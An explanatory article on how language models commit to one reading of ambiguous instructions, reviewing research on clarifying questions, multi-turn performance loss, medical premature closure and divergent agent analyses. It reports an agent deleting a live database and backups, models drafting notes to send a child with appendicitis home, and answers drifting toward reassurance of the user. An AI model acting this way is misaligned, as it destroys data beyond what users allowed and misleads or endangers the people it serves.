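# When language models commit to one reading of an ambiguous instruction

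## Ambiguous requests and what it means to commit to a reading

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies sell such programs as assistants that answer questions, write code and operate other software. People write to these assistants much as they write to colleagues, leaving out details and using words with more than one meaning. A request therefore often has several readings, which are the interpretations that its wording and context allow. An assistant usually follows one reading without mentioning the others.

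Suppose an employee types "Delete the old reports" to an assistant that has access to a shared folder. "Old" could mean old by date, say anything from before last year. It could also mean drafts that a newer version has replaced. A report from 2019 that nobody ever revised goes under the date reading and stays under the other. A draft from last Tuesday with a new version on Wednesday has the opposite fate. The assistant has roughly five ways to respond:

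- A silent guess. It deletes everything from before last year and announces that the job is done.
- A stated assumption. It works on the same reading but adds that it took "old" to mean older than a year.
- Answers to several readings. For a deletion, this would mean listing the files that each reading would remove and letting the employee choose.
- A clarifying question, such as "Do you mean reports from before last year, or drafts that have a newer version?"
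- A refusal. It declines to delete anything.

The stated assumption and the multiple answer are both hedges, because they bring the ambiguity into view without asking the user to resolve it.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested similar requests. They wrote 69 families of software-maintenance tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. Within each family they kept the files and tools fixed and changed only the instruction, which ranged from naming its target in full to using a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several candidates. Across five combinations of agent and model, refusals made up at most 2.5% of runs, while the share of runs that ended in a clarifying question ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%. Some runs fitted none of the five responses because the agent wrote an analysis or a plan and then stopped without acting or asking.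 Ji and colleagues also cite the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the company's live database and its backups. Nothing in the instruction had confined the agent to the test environment.

Researchers disagree about which responses to an ambiguous request count as good. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, classes a silent guess as a "silent failure", but it also fails an agent that states a constraint it invented ("I will assume the data is sorted"), because doing so bypasses clarification. *It Depends* (2025), a study of ambiguous references, counts a hedge as correct if it mentions at least one of the candidates. The same stated assumption could therefore pass one test and fail the other, so any figure for how often models handle ambiguity depends on which responses the test accepts.

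*Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025) compares strategies by user awareness and risk. Silently rewriting the request leaves the user unaware and carries a high risk if the rewrite is wrong; a long answer that covers several readings gives some awareness at low risk; a clarifying question gives full awareness at no risk. "No risk" seems too generous, because *ClarEval* records agents that ask "Can you provide more details?" without saying which details, which uses up a turn and settles nothing. Timing also matters for a deletion, because the employee can object only if the model states its assumption before deleting the files, rather than explaining it afterwards.

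### Ambiguity and underspecification

An ambiguous request has two or more plausible readings that call for different responses, while an underspecified request has a clear meaning but omits something the assistant needs to carry it out well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) describes a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The phrase has only one meaning, but it doesn't tell the listener which sister. An employee's request to "delete the old reports" is both ambiguous and underspecified. Even after the employee clarifies that "old" refers to the reports' dates, the assistant still lacks a cutoff.

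*Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) instead treats underspecification as the wider category. Every ambiguous sentence is underspecified, because further information would pick out the right reading, but a sentence like "Don't spend too much" can have one reading and still leave open what the listener should save. The narrower usage is more convenient for studying assistants, since choosing between readings is a different task from supplying missing information. But the distinction doesn't predict how annoyed the user will be. The encyclopedia's example, "I ordered filet mignon", has a single meaning and leaves open whether the meat arrives cooked, yet a diner who gets it raw will still complain that this was not what the order meant.

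Models often meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three kinds of application, left some of them out of the instructions, and checked whether the output met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the model satisfied the missing requirement more than 98% of the time. But when the model or the wording of the prompt changed, performance was about twice as likely to get worse on an unstated requirement as on a stated one.

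Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) distinguish eleven types of ambiguity in *A Taxonomy of Ambiguity Types for NLP*. The first four rows of the table use their examples, and the last row comes from Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*.

| Kind | Example | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sense | "We finally reached the bank" | A financial institution | The side of a river |
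| Syntax | "The girl hit the boy with the book" | The girl had the book | The boy had the book |
| Scope | "Every student read two poems" | Each student read two, perhaps different ones | There are two particular poems that all of them read |
| Reference | "Abby told Brittney that she upset Courtney" | Abby upset Courtney | Brittney upset Courtney |
| Missing time or place | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | On American television | On British television |

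The MasterChef question is underspecified on the strict definition, but most datasets label such questions ambiguous, so results about "ambiguous questions" often concern missing times and places more than double meanings. The distinctions in the upper rows can matter just as much in practice. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. Each reading needs a different database query.

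### From a request to a response

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Delete the old reports" is about four tokens. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, often several thousand, and revises it in a series of steps called layers. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In the usual design, each revision can use the hidden states of earlier tokens but not later ones, so what the model computes at "old" can reflect "Delete the" but not "reports".

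From the last token's hidden state at the final layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a request $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

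Suppose that a model given the instruction "Delete the old reports" has a 70% chance of going by date and a 30% chance of going by version. Out of 50 samples, about 35 will delete by date and 15 by version. The model assigns probability to both readings, but the employee sees only one sample, which follows one of them.

The draw itself can make the choice. Say that every response begins "I'll delete the reports", which fits both readings. In responses that go by date the next word is "from" nine times in ten, and in responses that go by version it is "from" one time in fifty. If the software happens to draw "from", the share of the remaining possibilities that go by date becomes

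$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.02} \approx 0.99.$$

One word has moved the balance from 70% to 99%. The calculation only sorts outputs into groups and does not require anything inside the model to correspond to a reading.

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, tried to recover every valid answer that a given model could produce to 100 carefully checked ambiguous questions. They scored each method from 0 to 100, penalising both missed and wrong answers. With GPT-5.5, drawing 50 samples scored 61.8, while asking once for a list of every plausible answer scored 68.5. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, sampling did better, scoring 33.1 against 23.4 for the list. So a strong model can have readings available that it seldom gives when it simply answers. Saparina and Lapata similarly found that readings written one after another in a single response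 are more varied than those from separate samples.

Tang and colleagues also point out that a model can choose only among answers it can produce. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two valid answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. If a model has no information about the 1967 film, it isn't setting aside an alternative when it answers "Scarlett Johansson". Tang and colleagues call the full set of valid answers world ambiguity and the part the model can produce model ambiguity.

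Counting distinct answers can also miscount readings. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) uses the term latent ambiguity for cases where different readings lead to the same immediate answer. For example, if the reports from before last year are exactly the ones that have newer versions, the assistant deletes the same files under either reading of the employee's request, and the result doesn't show which reading it followed. A model can also give different answers to two phrasings of the same reading, and the disagreement then looks like ambiguity.

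### Four places where commitment can occur

Commitment is the point after which a model's preferred reading or answer no longer changes. "After" can refer to four different sequences, and mixing them up causes much of the confusion about the subject.

The shortest timescale on which a model can commit to a reading is a single pass through its layers. At an early layer, the hidden state for "reports" might be compatible with both readings of the request, and at a later layer with only one. The visible text would not show this change, so researchers have to examine the hidden states, for instance with probes (simple classifiers that read a property off them) or with steering (adding a chosen direction to them to see whether behaviour changes).

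A model also processes the request word by word. If the employee had written "Delete the old reports, but keep the final version of each", the model might favour the date reading up to the comma but the other reading by the end of the sentence. Later words cannot change the hidden states at "old", but the hidden states at those later words can still favour the other reading. The point of commitment across the request is then the word after which the preference stops changing.

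Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning trace is a third place where a model can commit to a reading. Each sentence of the trace becomes input for the next, so a line such as "the user wants everything from before last year gone" can make the date reading more probable from there on. Saparina and Lapata warn that a model may use thousands of tokens on a wrong interpretation and reinforce its original error. But a model can also name a reading without committing to it. In one trace they print, the model is asked "What other state ruled it?" about Silesia, just after a question about Bohemia. It calls the early Polish state "the most direct answer" but keeps considering other candidates, and its response offers five. Saparina and Lapata had trained that model to list readings, so it is hardly typical.

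Commitment can also build up across the turns of a conversation. If the assistant has deleted files by date and the employee writes "now do the same with the slides", the earlier exchange is part of the new input and makes the date reading more likely again. A user can often undo this kind of commitment with one sentence, but that does not restore the deleted files.

Evidence about one sequence does not carry over to another. A model whose late layers clearly favour one reading at the end of the request might still switch readings two paragraphs into its reasoning. Sampling a single word might also settle the reading for a model that had both available throughout.

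### Early and premature

A commitment is premature if the model makes it before getting information that it could easily have obtained and that would have changed its choice. If the shared folder contains no replaced drafts, an assistant that settles on the date reading within a few layers has not committed prematurely, because nothing it could have learned afterwards would have changed its choice. A late commitment can still be premature, as when an agent reasons for three pages about the word "old" and then deletes by date without opening the file in the same folder that explains how the team marks its old reports.

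Listing a folder's contents to resolve an ambiguity takes a second, while asking an employee who is on a flight may hold up the work for a day. How much delay is justified depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. There is less reason to wait before a deletion that the employee can reverse from a recycle bin than before a permanent one.

The definition depends on what the model would have done with the missing information, which a single transcript cannot show. Measuring this requires running the request many times with the information and many times without it, because two samples can differ by chance. Without that comparison, a count of silent guesses is only a count of commitments, an unknown share of which were harmless.

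### AmbigQA and the three views

Much of the research tests models on AmbigQA, a dataset that Sewon Min and colleagues released in 2020. It contains 14,042 questions that people typed into a search engine. More than half are ambiguous, and for each of those the dataset gives several specific rewrites, each with its own answer. For example, "Who played Annie?" needs a separate question for each of the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Su and Cardie drew a random sample of 1,000 questions, of which 575 were labeled ambiguous, and those broke down into 2,460 specific questions, a little over four each.

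The rewrites make the dataset useful because an ambiguous question and its rewrite form a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the property under study. A researcher can therefore compare what a model does with and without the missing detail. Tang and colleagues found that some annotations were incomplete or mistaken, so they assembled the smaller checked set, and they think these errors explain much of the gap between their results on the two sets. The stakes in AmbigQA are also much lower than in the shared folder example, since a wrong guess about *Annie* answers the wrong question but destroys nothing.

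There are three competing views of the models' behaviour. One is that models settle on a reading too soon, before they have taken in or asked for information that would have changed it. Another is that acting on the most likely reading is usually right, because context tends to favour it and questions take up the user's time and patience. The third, which Su and Cardie defend, is that models often detect the ambiguity and answer anyway, because their training rewarded direct answers.

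## The case that models settle on a reading too soon

When the assistant deletes every report from before last year, it makes a decision that belonged to the employee, because the employee knows which files the team still uses and the assistant has only a short instruction. Asking would have let the employee decide, but agents seldom ask. If the assistant says only that the job is done, the employee may not learn that there was a choice until somebody looks for one of the deleted reports.

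The guess also carries over into later turns. To undo it, the model would have to treat one of its own earlier lines as an assumption, but that line can look just like a fact the employee supplied. On this view, a silent guess is worse than an ordinary mistake because the user cannot see it and the model rarely goes back to it.

The claim that models rarely revise their first reading needs the most evidence, because a hasty guess does little harm in a conversation if the user's next message corrects it.

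### Requests that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tests how models perform when the details of a task arrive over several turns. The researchers took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces called shards. The first shard gives the general aim, and each later shard adds one detail. For example, an arithmetic problem opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later shards add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, but a model that works it out before it is given the melting rate will get three.

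Most of the shards in their examples supply a missing fact, so the study is mainly about underspecified requests. But some shards resolve an ambiguity. One database task opens with "Let's find large stores", and the user explains only later that a store's size means the number of products it carries rather than, say, its floor area.

A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, had the whole instruction and revealed at most one shard of it per turn. It chose the shard that best fitted the conversation, so an assistant that asked how many snowballs Jay wanted would normally get that number. The assistant received no warning that details would come gradually. Software scored every attempt at an answer, and the conversation ended when an attempt was right or the shards ran out. The assistant's best attempt counted as its score, so it had several chances, while the ordinary version of the task allowed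 one.

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 of these conversations with 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in shards. The paper's headline scores are 90% with the complete instruction and 65% with shards, but these can't be averages over all six tasks, because captions and summaries scored far below 90% even with complete instructions. Averaged over every model and task, the relative drop was 39%.

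Splitting an instruction into shards also rewords it, and the rewording could have lost information. To test this, Laban and colleagues gave the models all the shards at once as a bulleted list. Scores stayed at 95.1% of the original level, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

They then divided the drop into lost ability and lost reliability. Each model attempted each instruction ten times, which gives a set of scores $S$ from 0 to 100. With $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ for the 90th and 10th percentiles of those scores, aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ are

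$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S).$$

Aptitude is roughly how well a model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Two models with the same average score can differ on both measures. Suppose each averages 60 over ten instructions. If the first solves six of them every time and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If the second solves nine of them on six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the tenth, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

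When the details of an instruction arrived gradually, the models' aptitude fell by 16% on average, while their unreliability rose by 112%. For the same instruction, a good run typically scored about 50 points higher than a bad one. So the models could usually still do the task, but whether they did varied from one conversation to the next.

### Whether early answers cause the drop

If early guesses lower scores, models should do better in conversations where they wait longer before answering. Laban and colleagues sorted the code and arithmetic conversations by when the model first attempted an answer. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. They could not make this comparison for the other four tasks, because models usually attempted an answer on the first turn.

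That contrast probably overstates how much answering early hurts performance. The models chose when to answer, so the early and late groups may differ in other ways, such as how hard the problems were. The sorting may also be flawed, because the simulation stops as soon as an answer is right. If "the last fifth" refers to the turns that a conversation actually had, any conversation where the model's first attempt is right lands in the last group.

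The answers themselves are better evidence that models keep their early guesses. In four of the tasks, each new attempt tended to be longer than the one before, and the final attempts were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer. Laban and colleagues think the models kept material from earlier attempts that the user's later details had made unnecessary.

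Randomness early in the conversation also seems to matter a great deal. Developers can lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of each token is. At the lowest temperature, GPT-4o's unreliability was only 2.8 points on complete instructions but still about 30 with shards, even when the simulated user also ran at the lowest temperature. Small differences remain at that setting, and in a long conversation one different word in an early turn can change everything after it.

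Some of the drop came from models overlooking information the user had given them, which can happen without any early guess about what the user meant. In the summarising task, the user supplied new documents at each turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the models' citations were to the newest documents, 13% to those from the first turn and only 8% to those from the second.

### The objection that the test withholds the facts

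A critic can say that this experiment makes any answer look hasty. The experimenters hid part of the task, let the model respond, and counted the response against it if the hidden part mattered. The model could not have known that more was coming. The scoring did not penalize the model for asking a question, but a real user might have preferred a quick draft to correct. Laban and colleagues themselves describe the work as a stress test, not a measurement of natural conversation.

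Withholding details does have some basis in how people behave. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to convey fully specified tasks through a chat window and typed the whole instruction only 34% of the time. The models could also have asked for the missing details, since the simulated user was there to answer.

The best response to the critic comes from two variations on the experiment. In one, the user repeated all the earlier shards at every turn. In the other, the conversation ran as before until the end, when the user told the model that its answers so far were wrong, listed every shard again and asked for one more try. The scores below are averages over four tasks.

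| How the instruction arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in its original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All shards at once | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One shard per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One shard per turn, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One shard per turn, then a full restatement | 66.5 | 76.6 |

After the full restatement, GPT-4o had every fact from the plain list, plus the information that its earlier answers were wrong. It still scored 14 points lower than with the list alone. Missing facts can't explain that gap. The difference was the earlier conversation, which included the model's own failed attempts. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem either, since repeating the earlier shards at every turn recovered only about six of GPT-4o's lost points.

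"Rarely goes back" is too strong. The restatement raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, which means the model succeeded in roughly two in five of the conversations it would otherwise have failed.

A commitment is premature only if the missing information was easy to get and would have changed the choice. Both conditions hold here on average, since one question would usually have revealed the missing detail, and models that had all the details nearly always did better. But the 39% drop does not measure premature commitment, because an early answer that the model later corrects is not a commitment. The gap that remains after the restatement comes closer to measuring it, but Laban and colleagues tested only two models this way. All 15 models in the main experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may recover better.

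Telling GPT-4o in its instructions that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification raised its average score by only about one point. The two models in the study that write out long reasoning before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, saw their scores fall about as much as the rest. Laban and colleagues suggest that these models' longer replies contained more assumptions, which the models then confused with what the user had said.

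### Medical questions without a right answer

Doctors use the term premature closure for settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) apply the term to language models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* and define it broadly, as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty". They tested five models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4) in three settings, only one of which is about missing information.

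The first setting used multiple-choice questions from American licensing exams and from African medical schools. The researchers deleted the correct option from half of the questions. The prompt allowed models to abstain, but they chose one of the remaining options on 55% to 81% of the altered American questions and on 53% to 82% of the altered African ones. When a stricter prompt told models to abstain unless they were highly confident, the average rate of choosing an option fell from about 70% to 48% on both sets. On the unaltered questions, the stricter prompt reduced accuracy by only about one point for four of the five models, and by more for Grok 3.

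Deleting the correct option makes a question unanswerable, not ambiguous. Suppose a quiz asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Brisbane. The question has one clear meaning, and every option is wrong. Someone who picks Sydney has answered wrongly but not prematurely, because all four options could be rejected without any clarification of the question.

In the second setting, which has more to do with ambiguous requests, Handler and colleagues used 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with labels and scoring criteria from physicians. Of these questions, 181 lacked important context but contained no sign of danger. On those, GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of premature closure, at 73.2%, and DeepSeek R1 had the highest, at 96.1%. On another 180 questions, which also lacked context but might have been urgent, the models' rates were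 between 5.0% and 35.8%. The researchers infer that models respond to signs of danger but are much less sensitive to missing context.

The scoring rules weaken that inference. A response to a low-risk question counted as premature closure if it answered without seeking clarification, while a response to an urgent question counted if it gave advice without appropriately directing the patient to care. The two figures therefore measure different behaviours, and a model that tells worried patients to see a doctor but seldom asks questions would produce this contrast.

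The low-risk rule may also penalise hedging. In one example, a patient mentions recurring hand tremors and gives little context. Grok 3 responded with a detailed list of possible causes, some interim advice and a recommendation for follow-up care. Handler and colleagues present this as premature closure, and the response scored only 0.08 on the physicians' criteria. But a list of possible causes keeps several explanations open, so it is closer to a hedge than to a silent guess. The baseline prompt also included a request for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which does little to encourage a clarifying question.

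The objection about withheld facts is stronger here than for the sharded conversations. Each model gave a single response and no patient replied, so we can't tell whether an answer to a clarifying question would have changed the advice. Physicians judged that these questions needed more context, so many of the answers probably were premature. But a model that always asked a question would score perfectly on the low-risk set. As a check, Handler and colleagues included 250 questions with enough context, and on these the models asked for clarification or urged the patient to seek care only 3.5% of the time. The stricter prompt didn't raise that figure.

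The third setting consisted of 191 questions that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers. In one, a five-year-old has the classic signs of appendicitis, and the user tells the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan under both prompts, sometimes after naming appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis. The average failure rate across all 191 questions was 78%, and every model failed at least half the time, even with the safety prompt. This may be the paper's most alarming result, but the appendicitis case is not an example of committing too early, because the models already had the decisive facts.

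Language models also served as judges in the two open-ended settings. The main results use GPT-5.4's judgments, even though it was one of the models tested. Claude Opus 4.7, the second judge, agreed with it fairly well (a kappa of 0.685, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance).

### Firmer explanations without new evidence

The experimenters in both of those studies had a right answer, or at least a safe one, in mind. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where nobody knows the answer. They generated 604 short accounts of puzzling social behaviour. In one, the narrator shares some good news and a friend, Sarah, says flatly, "You should be proud of that achievement", then turns back to her drink. Sarah might be envious, tired or sincerely pleased.

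Eight models discussed each account over four turns, and the user never added any facts about the event. Another model then rated every explanation on a three-point scale of certainty. "She might be distracted" counts as possible, "she was probably distracted" as likely, and an unqualified "she was distracted" as high certainty. Two psychologists checked a sample of the ratings. These are the average results when the user disclosed nothing about their own mental health:

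| Turn | What the user asked for | Possible | Likely | High certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As many explanations as the model can think of | 93.6% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| 2 | What the model thinks explains the behaviour | 53.6% | 44.6% | 1.9% |
| 3 | The same, because the user still feels unsettled | 73.6% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| 4 | The same, because the user needs a clear answer | 60.7% | 34.2% | 4.9% |

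Fong and colleagues conclude that commitment can strengthen even when the evidence hasn't changed. The table supports this only in part. The big jump comes between the first and second turns, when the user stops asking for a list and asks for the model's opinion instead. A model that obeyed both requests would show the same jump. Between the second and third turns, the question stays nearly the same and the models become more tentative. On average, high certainty ends up almost exactly where it began, but the models differ widely. DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 2.5% to 18.3%, while six of the eight models finished below 2.2%.

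In a better comparison, Fong and colleagues gave the models the fourth request with no conversation before it. They report that answers after the full conversation were more certain than these direct answers, and more favourable to the user. That does suggest the conversation had an effect, since the request was identical.

The explanations also became more favorable to the narrator over the conversation. Fong and colleagues scored each explanation $+1$ if it reflected well on the narrator, $-1$ if it reflected badly and $0$ if neither, multiplied the score by a certainty weight of one third, two thirds or one, and averaged the results. Expressed as a percentage, the average rose from 3.8 on the first turn to 17.7 on the last. When the user had mentioned symptoms of social anxiety, it rose from 5.2 to 23.4. The researchers suggest that models treat repeated questions as a sign of dissatisfaction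 and respond with reassurance.

None of this shows that the models were wrong or premature. The accounts don't establish what Sarah was thinking. A question such as "Has she been like this before?" might have helped, but the user's lines were scripted, so the models couldn't have got an answer. A remaining worry is that a model can come to favour one reading of an event because the user keeps asking about it.

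### One question and two opposite trends

A single conversation shows only one choice of reading. To see the alternatives, Gao and Xiao (*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, 2026) gave the same research task to 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A hundred ran on the model Sonnet 4.6 and fifty on Opus 4.6. Each copy used ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, to answer six questions about how the market had changed. The copies worked alone and could not see one another's results.

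One question was "Did daily trading volume change over time?" Ninety agents took volume to mean the dollar value of the trades and found that it rose by about 6.1% a year. The other sixty took it to mean the number of shares and found that it fell by about 4.6% a year. Both results can be right, because the price of SPY roughly doubled over the decade, so fewer shares could be worth more money. Agents that shared a reading disagreed very little, and the choice of reading accounted for 95% of the variation in the answers across all agents.

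The split disappeared when the instructions defined the quantity. They defined the quoted spread, a measure of trading costs, as the difference between the lowest price a seller would accept and the highest price a buyer would pay. All 150 agents found that the spread had narrowed, and their estimates were close together. Spread and volume are different quantities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, but it is consistent with the open wording having caused the disagreement.

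The choice of reading depended partly on the model. Opus agents chose dollars 80% of the time, while Sonnet agents split evenly. On a question about market efficiency, every Opus agent used one statistical measure and 87% of the Sonnet agents used another. Someone who ran a single agent would have received a confident report with no indication that another run or another model might have shown the opposite trend.

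The agents gave up their readings easily, though for no good reason, which counts against the view that models get stuck on their first reading. Gao and Xiao later showed each agent five highly rated reports, two of which measured volume in dollars, two in shares and one in number of trades. Afterwards 136 of the 150 agents changed their measure. Most of those that had used dollars switched to shares, and vice versa. Gao and Xiao call this imitation without understanding. Written criticism from other AI agents had also led many of them to change their methods, but the overall spread of results stayed about the same.

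The original choices would be hard to call wrong. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) point out that many research questions have no single best analysis, and that the agents mostly chose between methods that human researchers also use. Humans disagree in similar ways. In *Non-Standard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues gave one dataset to 164 research teams and found that the differences between teams were about as large as the ordinary statistical uncertainty in their estimates.

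The choices weren't clearly premature. The agents had no human to consult and couldn't tell from ten years of trading records which kind of volume the researchers meant. They did have the data to calculate both trends, so they could have hedged by reporting both. But the results file they had to fill in called for one estimate per question, which may have discouraged this.

Looking for the alternatives in advance is affordable. In their later paper, Gao and Xiao had agents list the defensible choices behind ten published studies, discard the invalid ones and run the rest, which cost tens of dollars per study. The choices that could most easily overturn a study's conclusion had mostly gone undiscussed in its published text. An agent that did the same for the question about trading volume would have given the user both trends and let the user say which one mattered.

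## The case that acting on the likeliest reading is usually right

Someone who thinks models should usually act on the likeliest reading would argue that few requests are as evenly balanced as the one that split the Claude Code agents sixty to forty over the meaning of "trading volume". "She's from Boston" could mean Boston, Georgia, as Zhang and Choi point out in *Clarify When Necessary* (2025), but it hardly ever does. People leave out details because they expect the listener to fill them in from context, and a listener who asked about every one would be tiresome.

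An assistant should normally follow the reading that context favours. A question interrupts the user, sometimes over a possibility they hadn't considered. The user can often correct a wrong first draft in one message ("no, the ones we've replaced"), and some users don't know what they want until they see a draft. On this view, an assistant should ask only when the question would prevent more trouble than it causes, and most questions wouldn't.

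### When a question is worth asking

Let $p$ be the probability that the likeliest reading is the one the user meant. Acting on a wrong reading costs $L$ and asking a question costs $c$, both in the same unit, say minutes of the employee's time. The reply settles the matter with probability $q$, and if it doesn't, the assistant falls back on the likeliest reading. Acting at once then loses, on average,

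$$(1-p)L.$$

Asking always costs $c$. The assistant still goes wrong if the reply settles nothing and the likeliest reading is mistaken, so asking loses

$$c + (1-q)(1-p)L.$$

Asking is better when its total is the smaller of the two, which simplifies to

$$q(1-p)L > c.$$

The left side is the expected loss that asking prevents. Suppose $p = 0.8$, $q = 0.9$ and $c = 1$. If a wrong reading causes a loss of 10, the left side is 1.8 and the assistant should ask. If the loss is 3, the left side is 0.54 and the assistant should act.

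Suppose the employee had typed "Summarise the old reports". If the model summarised the wrong ones, the employee might lose three minutes noticing the mistake and writing again. If it deleted the wrong ones, restoring them from a recycle bin might take ten minutes. If the deletion were permanent, rewriting them might take 1,000 minutes, or about two working days.

| Task | Loss if wrong | Average loss from acting | Average loss from asking | Ask if $p$ is below |
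|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | 3 | 0.6 | 1.06 | 63% |
| Delete, with a recycle bin | 10 | 2 | 1.2 | 89% |
| Delete permanently | 1,000 | 200 | 21 | 99.9% |

The word "old" is equally ambiguous in every row, but the right response differs. A benchmark that counts every silent guess as a failure would also penalize guessing on the summary, where it is the better policy.

Even when the assistant asks a question first, the permanent deletion has an average loss of 21 minutes. Nearly all of that comes from the one case in ten where the reply doesn't resolve the ambiguity and the assistant deletes the files anyway. It would do better to leave them alone.

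Both $q$ and $c$ also vary a lot. A vague question such as "Can you provide more details?" has a low $q$, and even a precise one may get an incomplete reply. With $q = 0.2$, asking is no longer worthwhile for the deletion with a recycle bin. The burden of asking, $c$, depends on how urgent the task is and how busy the user is. Deleting old reports can usually wait until the employee's flight lands, but a summary for a meeting in an hour can't. When the answer is in a file that the agent can open in a second, $c$ is close to zero, so this argument doesn't justify guessing without looking.

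### How often one reading dominates

Zhang and Choi tested how much clarification helps GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama 2, all now very old models, on three tasks. The first was answering questions from AmbigQA. The second was translating English sentences into French, such as "I've never seen so much dough!", where the right French word depends on whether "dough" means pizza dough or money. The third was inference, in which the model reads a short context and decides whether a claim about it is true, false or inconclusive.

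Zhang and Choi needed to know what the user meant before they could score an answer. For AmbigQA, they used the answer that the underlying dataset had recorded before anyone listed the alternative readings, and treated it as a sample of what people usually mean. GPT-3 got 51.8% of these questions right without any clarification, but only 22.7% when every listed reading had equal weight. Its default answers therefore fitted common readings much better than rare ones.

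Part of that gap may simply come from how the questions are counted. Of the 1,482 questions, 830 had only one reading, and these make up a smaller share of the total if each reading of an ambiguous question counts separately. The recorded answer is also only a proxy for what the person asking wanted.

Clarifying every question raised GPT-3's score from 51.8% to 61.8%, or ten more right answers per hundred clarifying questions. By the decision rule, asking every time is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than ten times as bad as an additional question. That seems unlikely for "Who won the US Open?", where a user who meant the women's singles can say so. The translation sentences came from a set designed to be highly ambiguous, and Zhang and Choi treated both meanings as equally likely. Clarification raised GPT-3's score on the ambiguous sentences from 50.0% to 85.8%, so asking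 is worthwhile there once a mistake is about three times as bad as a question.

These estimates of how much a clarifying question helps are generous, because GPT-3.5 wrote both the questions and the users' replies and was given the list of possible readings. Even so, both Llama 2 models translated worse with the clarification than without it, so a reply that would resolve the ambiguity for a person may not help a model. Zhang and Choi attribute the drop to the models' weak French.

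### Choosing which requests to ask about

If most requests have one dominant reading, the assistant's task is to pick out the exceptions. A clarifying question is useful only if the model is unsure what the user wants and would know the answer once it found out, so spotting likely errors isn't enough to decide when to ask. For example, a model that doesn't know who won the women's singles will get the US Open question wrong whether or not it asks which event the user meant.

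Zhang and Choi's method, Intent-Sim, tries to isolate the uncertainty about what the user wants. The model writes a clarifying question, then plays the user and replies to it ten times. A second model groups replies that mean the same thing. If $\hat{P}(i)$ is the share of replies in group $i$, the uncertainty is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i \hat{P}(i)\log_2 \hat{P}(i),$$

which is zero when all the replies agree and rises as they spread out. One of their examples is "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" Four in five simulated users wanted the awards she won, and the rest wanted her nominations. The entropy is 0.72 bits, and the share of the largest group, 0.8, serves as a rough estimate of $p$.

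The first measure of the method, AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a request that would benefit from clarification above one that wouldn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second, a budget test, lets the method ask about a fixed share of requests and measures how much of the full improvement from clarification it captures. Asking about a random 30% of requests would capture about 30%.

| Task | Model | AUROC of Intent-Sim | Improvement captured by asking about 30% |
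|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | GPT-3 | 0.628 | 49% |
| Questions | Llama 2 7B | 0.501 | 26% |
| Questions | Llama 2 13B | 0.570 | 37% |
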